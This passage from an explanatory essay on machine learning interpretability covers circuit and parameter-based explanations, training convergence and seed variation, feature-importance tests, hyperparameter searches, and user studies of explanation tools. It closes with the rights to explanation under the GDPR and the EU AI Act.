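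The standard method averages over all examples, so it can merge different mechanisms into one circuit that still scores well. Rai and colleagues therefore sort the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco and Rohr, 2026) also found that circuits for single prompts fall into clear clusters. As with Amoukou and Brunel's regions, an explanation for each group may be the best compromise between one that covers a single input and one that averages over all inputs. But to make a prediction, a person would also have to know which group a new prompt belongs to.

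Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set out a condition for adding up local explanations. They divide a network's weights into small parts and estimate which parts each input needs. If input x₁ needs the set S₁ and input x₂ needs S₂, then using both sets together should leave both outputs nearly unchanged:

f(x₁ with S₁) ≈ f(x₁ with S₁ and S₂)

f(x₂ with S₂) ≈ f(x₂ with S₁ and S₂)

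Without this condition, one could invent a separate part for each input, one that produces the right output for that input. Each local explanation would look perfect, but together they would be a list of memorized answers and explain nothing about how the network works.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 are needed for each token. Running only the needed parts gave predictions about as good as the original model made after 12% of its training. The condition held only in part. A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded parts found some that changed the output moderately, but a search 16 times longer found some that changed it drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough for local explanations to add up. But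 they changed the emoticons that the model predicts by editing a single part by hand, so at least some parts can be used to predict what an edit will do. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a related method to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters.

### Is there a short explanation to find?

Some critics doubt that a network's behaviour can be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott share this doubt in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025) because they see AI models as complex systems, which they argue researchers should study from the top down. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

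Turner and colleagues reply that the same network can look dense in one set of units and sparse in another. They suspect their millions of weights reflect a poor choice of units. For example, they think grouping tokens by language or part of speech might make the connections simpler. This is possible, but nobody has yet found such units, even for their one-layer network.

Another reply is to expect less than a complete explanation. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, writing for the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, compare the study of AI models to biology, because the mechanisms of models and organisms both emerge without anyone designing them. Biologists make useful predictions about organisms that nobody can describe completely. By that standard, finding the bracket-counting circuit is a success because a person who knows the circuit can predict one kind of mistake on untested lists, even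 though the rest of the model remains unexplained.

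## What do technical users ask of an algorithm?

A person may understand how a trained model reaches an answer but know little about the algorithm that trained it. An engineer training a model wants to know whether the algorithm will converge on a solution, whether each feature is worth keeping and what the hyperparameters do. Lipton asks only the first of these questions, and also asks whether the solution is unique. Gohel, Singh and Mohanty (2021), in *Explainable AI*, extend his notion of decomposability to cover hyperparameters, and *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) lists inspecting and tuning models among the goals of data experts. The three questions seem to have no single source, so it is safest to treat them as working habits of people who build models.

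### Convergence

An engineer who says that training "converges" may mean that it stops at some answer, that it reaches the same answer from every starting point, or that it would give a similar model with new data or another random seed. An algorithm can have one of these properties but lack another. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and for a neural network it usually fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

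K-means, which sorts records into k groups, always stops, but the final groups can depend on where it starts. As Honegger describes it, the algorithm starts from k random centres, assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until no record changes group. Suppose a bank wants to sort four customers into two groups, and the customers have every combination of an income of $20,000 or $50,000 and debts of zero or $10,000. If both centres start at an income of $35,000, one with no debts and one with debts of $10,000, the algorithm stops at once with the customers grouped by debt. If one centre starts at an income of $20,000 and the other at $50,000, it groups them by income. The total squared distance from customers to their centres is nine times larger in the first grouping, but the algorithm cannot leave it. People therefore run k-means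 from several random starts, or place the first centres far apart.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one answer. Training minimises

F(w) = (1/n) · Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ · sᵢ)) + (λ/2) · Σ wⱼ²

where n is the number of applicants, sᵢ is the score of applicant i, and yᵢ is 1 if the right answer is "approve" and −1 if it is "reject". The w's are the weights, including the bias, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term measures how badly the scores fit the right answers. A lowest point must exist, because the penalty grows without limit as the weights do.

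Only one set of weights gives the lowest possible F. If two different sets did, the weights halfway between them would give an even lower F, which is impossible. The first term is convex, so its value halfway is no higher than the average of its values at the two ends. The penalty halfway is strictly lower than the average of its values at the ends, just as the square of 2 is 4 while the squares of 1 and 3 average 5.

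One can also say how long training takes. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, always in the direction in which F falls fastest. If the curvature of F always lies between μ and L, and the step size is 1/L, then after t steps

F(wₜ) − F(w*) ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵗ · (F(w₀) − F(w*))

where w₀ is the starting point and w* is the solution. For the loan model's three yes-or-no features, μ is at least λ and L is at most 1 + λ. With λ = 0.1, each step removes at least one eleventh of the remaining gap, so 73 steps are enough to cut the gap to a thousandth of its original size. With λ = 0.01 the guarantee needs 695 steps. A weaker penalty makes the answer slower to reach, though it remains unique.

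If the engineer drops the penalty, training on the loan model's decisions never reaches a final set of weights. If each feature has weight c and the bias is −1.5c, an applicant with two "yes" answers scores 0.5c, which logistic regression converts into a 62% probability of approval for c = 1, 99.3% for c = 10 and 99.995% for c = 20. Since the right answer is "approve", a larger c always fits better, and no finite c is best. The same is true of any data that some weighted sum can separate without error. All eight decisions are correct for any positive c, so the decisions can stop changing while the weights keep growing and the probabilities keep changing. The size of the weights therefore depends partly on how long the program ran, so it isn't purely a measure of how strongly a feature such as income counts.

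The solution is also unique only for a given dataset. The penalty limits how far it can move when the data change. With the loan features, replacing one of n records moves the weights by a distance of at most 4/(λn). For 1,000 records and λ = 0.1, this limit is 0.04, which is small. If 100 of the records are replaced, the limit is 4, which is so large that it provides almost no guarantee.

It is then better to measure the change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) describes a procedure that Riley and Collins proposed in 2023 for models of clinical risk. They retrain the model on each of 1,000 random samples of the original patients and see how much the predictions vary. They distinguish between the stability of the average prediction, the distribution of predictions, predictions for subgroups and predictions for individuals. The distinction matters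 because the average predicted risk can stay the same even if two patients' predicted risks are swapped.

### Neural networks from different seeds

The halfway argument fails for neural networks. Suppose one node in a layer responds to income and another to payments. Swapping the two nodes, with all their connections, gives a network with different parameters but the same outputs. Averaging the parameters of the two versions makes both nodes respond to a blend of income and payments, and the resulting network may be useless. The difference in parameters is harmless in itself, since the outputs agree. But networks can also differ in their outputs. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that this can happen even when two models learn from the same dataset, if the class of models is not convex and training involves chance.

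How much language models differ from seed to seed depends on the measure, and their overall loss hardly varies. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008. A difference of that size changes the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token by less than 1%. Varying only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, produced nearly as much variation as varying both.

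Scores on particular tests can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight runs of models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the initial weights differed. One benchmark, HellaSwag, stayed relatively stable, and so did the models' fit to Wikipedia text.

The most detailed comparison comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They took language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. For every token in a sample of text, they compared the probabilities that two models of the same size gave to each possible next token s:

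KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s) / q(s))

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models agree completely. By this measure, training had four phases. For about 16 steps the models treated all tokens as nearly equally likely and hardly changed. They then became more alike until about step 256, as they all learned how common each token is. They grew apart again until about step 2,000, as each began to use the context in its own way. After that the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

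Throughout this time every model was getting better at predicting text. An engineer who sees the loss level off would say that training had converged, but she can't tell from the loss whether another run would give the same answers. By the end, the models agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare words than they had at the start. A model's knowledge of rare facts may therefore depend on the seed more than its grammar does, although Fehlauer and colleagues tested fairly small models on only 4,662 tokens of English.

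There is also evidence that results are stable across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a first round of training on artificial data helps a model with three billion parameters. The effect had the same direction in all three seeds for every category of task, although a separate measure of how well the model retrieves text word for word improved in only two. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the pattern of similarities between a network's layers was almost identical across three seeds, with correlations above 0.99. This describes how the networks are organised, and two networks organised alike can still answer a question differently. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises earlier work on language models as showing that training is broadly stable across seeds, though some runs are outliers and a finished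 model can retain traces of its seed.

Engineers need to know how large a difference in results must be before they can distinguish it from chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing training recipes after one run of each. When the researchers repeated a single recipe with new seeds, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests, because that error bar only reflects the choice of test questions. If repeated runs of a recipe have a standard deviation of two points, a five-point gap between two recipes, each run once, could still be due to chance.

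### Two ways to test a feature

A feature is useful if the model predicts worse without it, and there are two ways to test this. *Permutation importance*, as *XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) describes it, randomly shuffles the feature's values among the records, which breaks their relation to the right answer, and measures how far the same trained model's accuracy falls. The alternative, often called *ablation*, is to delete the feature, train a new model and compare it with the original. Shuffling takes seconds, while ablation needs a new training run for every feature.

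The two methods can give completely different results when features overlap. Suppose the bank stores "sufficient income" twice, once from monthly figures and once from yearly ones, and the two columns are always identical. The right decisions still follow the two-of-three rule, and the eight kinds of applicant are equally common. One trained model might use only the monthly column, with a weight of 1. Another might give each income column a weight of ½. Both make the right decision for every applicant. The table shows how many points accuracy drops on average in each test.

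| Test | Model that uses only the monthly column | Model that uses both columns |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the monthly column | 25 | 12.5 |
| Shuffle the yearly column | 0 | 12.5 |
| Shuffle both columns together | 25 | 25 |
| Retrain without the monthly column | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain without the yearly column | 0 | 0 |
| Retrain without both | 25 | 25 |

For the first model, shuffling makes the monthly column look essential, because income decides the outcome for half of the applicants and shuffling gives half of those the wrong value. Retraining makes the same column look worthless, because the new model uses the yearly column instead. Both results are correct, since shuffling measures what this model relies on and retraining measures what the bank could stop collecting. But if an engineer retrained without each column in turn, saw no loss and then deleted both, accuracy would fall by 25 points.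 Testing related features as a group avoids this problem, but only if someone knows which features are related.

*The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an essay Lipton published on KDnuggets before his better-known paper, gives a medical version. Sugar intake ought to help predict diabetes, but if the model also has the patient's blood glucose, it will shift weight to that much better predictor. Sugar intake may then be useful only when blood glucose is missing. The essay also describes a problem with features that have the same value in 95% of cases. Such a feature can have a large weight and still play no part in most decisions. Shuffling its values would change fewer than 10% of the records, so its measured importance would be low, even if it decides the outcome for the few people who differ.

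Variation between training runs affects both tests. Retraining without a feature also changes the effect of the random seed, so a loss of half a point means little if ordinary reruns differ by a point. Shuffling avoids this problem because it tests one fixed model, but the result may not hold for a retrained model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared networks that differed only in the random parts of their training, and found that networks with similar accuracy may rely on different features. SHAP scores also vary with the random sample of records used for comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses one seed for training and another for that sample, so an engineer can see whether a change in a feature's score came from the model or the explanation.

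### A useful feature and an effect in the world

Neither test shows what would happen if somebody changed the feature in reality. Lipton's example of flu vaccination makes this easy to see with numbers. Suppose vaccination halves everyone's risk of flu:

| Group | Vaccinated | Flu cases among the vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Flu cases among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 older people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
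| 1,000 younger people | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

If a model's only input is whether a person is vaccinated, it will correctly predict a higher risk for vaccinated people, because most of them are old and vaccination is a sign of age. If the engineer adds age as an input, the weight on vaccination turns negative, and the feature is now useful because vaccines work. With a good measure of accuracy, the permutation importance of vaccination would be above zero in both models, so it would not show that the reason had changed. A health official who mistook the first model's weight for the effect of vaccination would advise people against the vaccine.

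Adding age gives the right answer here only because the example contains no other difference between the groups. In real data, as Lipton says, there can always be causes that nobody recorded. He thinks a model can suggest hypotheses about causes, which scientists would then have to test by experiment.

### What hyperparameters control

The effect of a hyperparameter can be hard to predict even when its meaning is easy to state. Maximum depth, for example, limits how many tests a decision tree applies before it reaches a prediction, so a tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ leaves. For the two-of-three loan rule, the best tree of depth one tests a single feature and classifies six of the eight applicants correctly. The best tree of depth two also gets six right, and the best tree of depth three gets all eight. An engineer who adds one level at a time and stops when accuracy no longer improves would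 stop at depth one and wrongly conclude that the other two features are useless.

The strength of a sparsity penalty determines how many features a linear model keeps. The lasso, the method with which LIME picks its words, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, its effect on each weight is simple:

new weight = sign(w) · max(|w| − λ, 0)

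Suppose the weights without a penalty are 0.9, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.05. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 they become 0.8, 0.4, −0.1 and 0, and with λ = 0.3 they become 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. A stronger penalty leaves fewer features to read, which is why people often call sparse linear models interpretable. It also shrinks the remaining weights, so a reader who takes 0.2 as the second feature's full strength underestimates it by more than half.

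The kind of penalty can determine whether training has a unique answer. If the weights of the two identical income columns must add up to 1, the lasso's penalty is 1 whether the model uses one column or divides the weight between them, so the outcome depends on details of the program. The squared penalty is 1 if all the weight is on one column but ½ if the columns share it equally, so training with this penalty always divides the weight equally. An engineer who switches from one penalty to the other may see a feature's importance appear or vanish even though the data and the accuracy have not changed.

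Most hyperparameters are harder to reason about, and their effects differ between algorithms. *ATMSeer* (2019), which presents a tool for watching an automated search, reports that random forests and a few other methods performed steadily over a wide range of settings, while support vector machines and simple neural networks produced poor models more often. For a given algorithm, the best settings changed from one dataset to another, so an engineer can't simply copy them from an earlier project.

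### Searches that hide the alternatives

Five hyperparameters with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, so engineers often leave the choice to a program that trains models with many different settings and returns the best one. Zöller and colleagues call such a program a black box that creates another black box. It usually doesn't report which settings it tried, which it skipped, or how close the next-best models were in performance. They note that these searches tend to find very different candidates with no significant difference in performance, in which case the top model may have ranked first because of a lucky random seed.

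They illustrate the loss with an imagined doctor who wants to predict heart disease. The top-ranked model relies heavily on the patient's sex, while the second relies on chest pain during exercise and performs about as well. The doctor prefers the second. She could be wrong, since men and women do differ in their risk of heart disease, but she can only choose if she sees both models. In another scenario, a researcher looks at the settings his program sampled and discovers that it chose them at random. It was supposed to learn from earlier results, but it never tried enough settings for any one model to start. The final accuracy, which was fairly good, would not have revealed this.

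Zöller and colleagues built a tool that displays the candidate models, their settings and the course of an automated search. Before designing it, they asked 36 people what they would need to know to trust such a search. Five wanted to change a model's settings themselves and see what happened. Commercial products often don't show the settings.

The usual way to find out which hyperparameters matter is to treat each training run in the search as a data record, with the settings as features and the model's score as the value to predict. Manai, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning*, did this for XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. They logged between 4,421 and 11,077 runs on each of four datasets and trained a second model, a surrogate, to predict the score from the settings. Permutation importance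 and SHAP, applied to the surrogate, show which settings it relies on.

The reliability of a hyperparameter ranking depends on how well the surrogate predicts scores. When tested on runs that weren't used to fit it, the best surrogate explained 92% of the variation in scores for census records, 70% for bank marketing, 42% for breast cancer and 43% for phishing websites. For the last two datasets, the ranking describes a surrogate that leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The settings may interact in complicated ways, or much of the variation may be chance, and the ranking alone doesn't show which.

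Manai and colleagues also let an engineer ask for alternatives. She fixes what she can't change, such as how many records have labels, and states what score she wants. The program looks for other settings that the surrogate predicts will reach that score. In one example with census records, 341 logged runs met the engineer's conditions. She started from one with a predicted score of about 0.72 and asked for a score between 0.70 and 0.80, and the program returned 16 alternatives. These are counterfactual explanations of a training run, like telling a rejected loan applicant what would have got the loan approved. The surrogate can be wrong about the settings it recommends, so the model has to be retrained with them as a check. Manai and colleagues do this, and report that one of their two methods often found real improvements.

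The same log includes choices made by people rather than by the program, such as how much of the data to label and how many missing values to tolerate. An engineer can therefore ask whether another week of labelling is likely to help more than another week of tuning.

Nobody can run thousands of full training runs of a large language model, and outsiders depend on what its developer releases. The Pythia models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied are among the most openly released. The collection includes ten separately trained models of each size, with copies saved throughout training, and researchers know the learning rate at each step. Without such releases, outsiders could not have seen the four phases of convergence. If a developer publishes only the finished model, an outsider can still shuffle its inputs, but can't test its convergence or its hyperparameters.

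### Algorithm, code and run

The three checks leave gaps, which an analysis by the philosopher Kathleen Creel helps to locate. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things a person can know about a computation:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn an input into an output.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
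- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and particular data.

She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Machine learning complicates the first because it involves two algorithms, the learning algorithm and the algorithm it produces. Someone may know every guarantee about how a network learns and trace each neuron's response to an image, yet still not know what rule the network uses to classify images.

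A proof of convergence applies to the learning algorithm as specified. If a programmer forgets to include the penalty, the proof no longer applies, but the program will still run and return weights. Creel calls such faults silent errors, and they occur in widely used scientific software. When cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation with two standard packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about. Permutation importance and hyperparameter searches use the actual code, so they may reveal an error that makes the model worse, but they are unlikely to reveal one that leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it.

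Other faults arise only when the program runs. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, which nobody could discover by reading the code. A more common case is a risk score for defendants that uses the number of earlier arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, the score will be biased even if the algorithm and the code are faultless. Training will converge as usual, and the number of arrests will look like a useful feature because the records that define the right answers share the bias.

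Differences between seeds also matter to technical users. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites an argument by Cooper, Frankle and De Sa that a machine learning program with an element of chance produces a distribution of outcomes rather than a single one. A bank that publishes its algorithm and code has therefore not specified which model it uses. It would also have to record the data, the seed and sometimes the hardware, since these determine which of the possible models assessed an applicant.

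### Planted faults

Explanation tools might close the gap, since a fault in the data often shows up in the model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists notice such faults. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a dataset of US census records, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and either an additive model (six people) or SHAP (five) as the explanation tool. The researchers had altered the data in four ways and added two questions about the model's limits.

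| Problem | What the researchers did | People who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal employees among three names for the same thing | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Replaced working hours with four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
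| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The participants did well on the last two problems, where the question prompted doubt. They succeeded in 11 of 44 cases on the four faults in the data, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Yet their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 strongly raised the predicted income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

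The fault with age would pass all three checks. Training converges, and age becomes a more useful feature than it should be, because an age of 38 now partly reveals the answer. A hyperparameter search would favour settings that exploit this. The chart showed the fault as a spike at 38, but most people who looked at the chart found a reason to accept the spike.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These people were less confident in the model, as they should have been, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as ready to deploy. People with the additive model read their charts more accurately than people with SHAP.

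The 2020 study had no group that worked without tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped a little or did harm. A later experiment with 119 practitioners, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), included such a group. People who had charts from an additive model or SHAP spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without tools, and their answers about the data and the model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools meant to make people think harder did not help either, and took more effort to use. The researchers' explanation is that people stop looking once they have an account that seems good enough, and a clear chart gives them one early. Practitioners could probably have spotted the fault with age without an explanation tool, by counting how many people in the data were 38.

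## Who needs which level of explanation?

Engineers need to know how a model works so they can build and improve it. A rejected loan applicant can't change the model, so she may need a different explanation. Zhou and Danks (2020) argue in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* that whether a model is intelligible depends on the person and their goal. Someone who only wants accurate answers can use a black box without losing anything they care about.

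Zhou and Danks use this to answer a familiar argument that intelligibility is a luxury. According to that argument, intelligible models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall, and will usually be worse. Zhou and Danks reply that this assumes accuracy is the only goal anyone could have.

### Three goals

Zhou and Danks sort people into three groups by what they want from a system, and illustrate them with face recognition:

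- *Affected people* don't operate the system, but its output matters to them. A woman whom the system has identified needs to know what made the difference: her appearance, the lighting or the camera, for example. Zhou and Danks call this difference-making intelligibility.
- *Users* apply the system to photographs. They need to know what an identification tells them, and under which conditions the system performs well enough to rely on. This is function-based intelligibility.
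- *Engineers* want to improve the system or adapt it to a new purpose. They need its causal process, which includes the architecture, the parameters, the training data and any later adjustments.

A person can know how a system's output depends on its inputs without knowing how the program computes it. For example, someone who knows that a system computes x² − y² can predict the effect of any change in x or y, whether the program squares both numbers and subtracts or multiplies x − y by x + y. Similarly, an applicant who knows the two-of-three loan rule doesn't need to know whether the bank's computer runs it as a sum or as a decision tree.

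Users need to know whether a new case is of the kind the system can handle, and a record of past success doesn't show this. A loan officer might have to know, for instance, that the developers built the model for personal loans and never tested it on businesses. Zhou and Danks think design documents usually contain this information. Information about the causal process is much harder to provide. They consider deep networks almost never intelligible in this sense, and companies often want to keep the details secret. But Zhou and Danks see secrecy as a limited problem, because only engineers need those details.

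Zhou and Danks define the groups by goals rather than job titles because a person's goal doesn't always match their job title. Anyone who wants to understand a system's inner workings counts as an engineer, whatever their job. A person's goals can also change. A member of the public might join a government agency that uses face recognition, and later begin to modify the system, and what she needs to know changes each time. Zhou and Danks suspect that people usually switch between goals instead of pursuing several at once, but they offer no evidence for this. They also accept that their three groups may not cover every goal.

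### Contesting the rule

Zhou and Danks say that affected people control, at most, the system's inputs, and can't change the system itself without substantial effort. This description fits an applicant who wants to do better next time, but not one who wants to appeal the decision.

Suppose an applicant has sufficient income, missed payments and short employment. The bank rejects her and truthfully writes that longer employment would have got her the loan. If the bank has recorded her employment wrongly, this is all she needs to point out the mistake. If the record is correct, and her employment is short because she stayed at home with small children, she may object that length of employment shouldn't count as much as income. To make that case she has to know the rule the bank applies to everyone. She can't work it out from the letter, because a bank that ignored missed payments and required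 both sufficient income and long employment could have sent her the same one.

An applicant who wants to know a model's whole decision rule doesn't need to know its mechanism. The rule states which inputs lead to which outputs, so she needs to know how changing the inputs would change the output for all possible applicants, not just for her. If the model uses three yes-or-no features, eight answers are enough, one for each combination. Nobody can list all the answers for a large model, and a few "what if" results won't establish its rule.

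Other objections depend on how the developers built the system. By asking "what if" questions, a defendant can learn that earlier arrests raise the risk score, but not that the arrest records are biased or that the developers trained the model on them. Zhou and Danks class training data as something for engineers. They could reply that a defendant who asks about it has adopted an engineer's goal. That reply would preserve their classification but undermine their reassurance about secrecy, because members of the public would then need what companies want to withhold.

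The same difficulty affects their most surprising conclusion, that a false statement can make a system more intelligible. They mean simplifications that help people reach their goals. For example, the bank might tell our applicant that it requires a clean payment record. This is false, since she could qualify through long employment instead, but it helps her qualify if she can repair her payment record sooner than she can lengthen her employment. If she wants to contest the rule, however, the simplification leads her to challenge a requirement that doesn't exist.

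### What people prefer

Radensky and colleagues cite earlier research in which data scientists found both local and global explanations useful, but novices preferred local ones and experts preferred global ones. The novices were still data professionals, so their preference is weak evidence of what loan applicants would prefer. Preferring an explanation doesn't show that it works better. Radensky and colleagues also cite a study of reoffending predictions by Dodge and colleagues (2019), in which people considered global explanations more useful for understanding the model, while local ones were more helpful for judging whether it was fair in particular cases.

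Experiments with a program that recommends research papers show how far people's opinions of explanations can differ from their performance with them. In the first experiment, 30 computer science researchers tried to make the recommendations as relevant as possible. A local explanation gave two to four terms that had led the program to suggest a particular paper. The global explanation listed the 80 most important terms for all recommendations. Half of the participants tried each kind in turn, and the other half had both together.

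People with both explanations felt better able to say how the program should improve than people with only one, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nine of the 30 said they had forgotten the local explanations or rarely used them, while one said this of the global explanation. The screen layout may have contributed to this difference. One participant noticed from the global list that the program favoured a certain author, and another used a local explanation to learn why an unexpected but interesting paper had appeared.

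The second experiment tested performance by having another 30 researchers judge which of six recommended papers were irrelevant, then predict how the program would rank three more. No kind of explanation led to reliably better answers. For one of the two topics, people with only the global explanation finished both tasks faster than people with both kinds. But this comparison was unplanned, and a follow-up with time limits found no clear improvement in performance from any kind of explanation. Computer scientists can often judge a paper by its title, so the explanations may have added little.

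### Understanding and trust

In one experiment, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019, *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*) measured what people understood about a model, what they thought they understood and how much they trusted it. The linear model used 15 features to sort applicants for a master's degree into four classes, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Most of the 199 online participants knew little or nothing about algorithms.

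A control group saw only a list of the features. The other participants each used one of four displays. The two static displays showed a fixed set of applicants with the model's decisions, and the two interactive ones let people change an applicant's features and see the resulting decision. One display of each type also had a chart showing how the weighted features added up to the decision.

Participants then answered 12 questions, such as whether a higher verbal or a higher quantitative test score would help an applicant more. Three questions were about features whose names the researchers had hidden, so that nobody could answer from general beliefs about universities. The table gives each group's average, with reliable differences from the control group in bold.

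| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | "I understand the algorithm" (1–7) | Trust (1–7) | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of features only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Static, no chart | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Static with chart | **6.0** | 5.0 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | **6.9** | **5.3** | 4.7 | **10.0** |
| Interactive with chart | **7.5** | **5.4** | 4.5 | **11.9** |

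Cheng and colleagues write that all four displays improved understanding, but by their own figures the gain from the static display without a chart could be due to chance. The chart added about one correct answer on average but didn't make people feel that they understood more. The researchers suggest that it may have made people aware of how complicated the model was.

No display affected trust. Some participants objected to a machine making the final decision at all, or wanted to put their case to an admissions officer in person, and knowing the weights doesn't address either objection. More trust wouldn't have been a success in itself, since the model had learned from 100 invented applicants whom two of the researchers had classified by hand.

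The interactive display without a chart provides what Zhou and Danks say affected people need, and it produced most of the gain, which partly supports their view. But the quiz covered only how inputs affect decisions, and no participant had to argue that the admissions rule was unfair. Participants also seem to have had the display available during the quiz. If so, those with an interactive version could have found some answers by trying different inputs.

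Cheng and colleagues found no sign that different people need different displays. Participants with a degree got about one more answer right. Those who described themselves as technically literate reported more understanding and trust, but did not score reliably higher. Neither education nor technical literacy changed how much a display helped. With only about 40 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

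### The duty to explain in data protection law

European law gives some people affected by a model's decisions a right to an explanation. The main provisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 data protection law. They cover decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as a refusal of credit.

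Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, a company that makes significant decisions about people by fully automated means must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it tells them how it uses their data. It often has to do this before making any decision, when the information can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words for information that people request, which they may do after a decision. Article 22 lets people contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions an explanation of a single decision.

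In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what Article 15 requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

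Telling someone that a model weights its inputs equally explains very little. A loan applicant who knows only that her three answers count equally can't tell how many "yes" answers the bank requires.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court proposed giving CK her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that get the same value. With these she could have worked out her own score, which is simulatability in Lipton's strict sense. The expert also wanted the firm to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the information.

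The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK has a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result, so the duty covers the system as well as the single decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

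In practice, a local explanation may be enough. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a difference-making explanation, the kind Zhou and Danks recommend for affected people. A bank can produce one by running its model on altered records. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that SHAP values are not a safe substitute.

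The words "actually applied" also leave less room for helpful falsehoods than Zhou and Danks do. If the Vienna court finds that the firm's real assessment differed from the one it described to CK, the firm must explain the difference, and a merely plausible explanation would not meet this standard. But CK may not be able to check the explanation herself. If the firm argues that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow Austria's law, which generally denied access in such cases.

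These duties could still change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR provisions cover only fully automated decisions, but a loan officer often makes the final decision after seeing a model's score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to such cases too. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

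That person can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain what part the system played in it and what its "main elements" were. The explanation mainly covers that one decision. A bank might have to say whether the loan officer could overrule the score, and which facts counted against the applicant. It would not have to describe how the model treats everyone else, although a person who objects to the rule would need to know that. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must allow people to challenge decisions effectively. No court has yet had to decide whether the article's wording goes that far.

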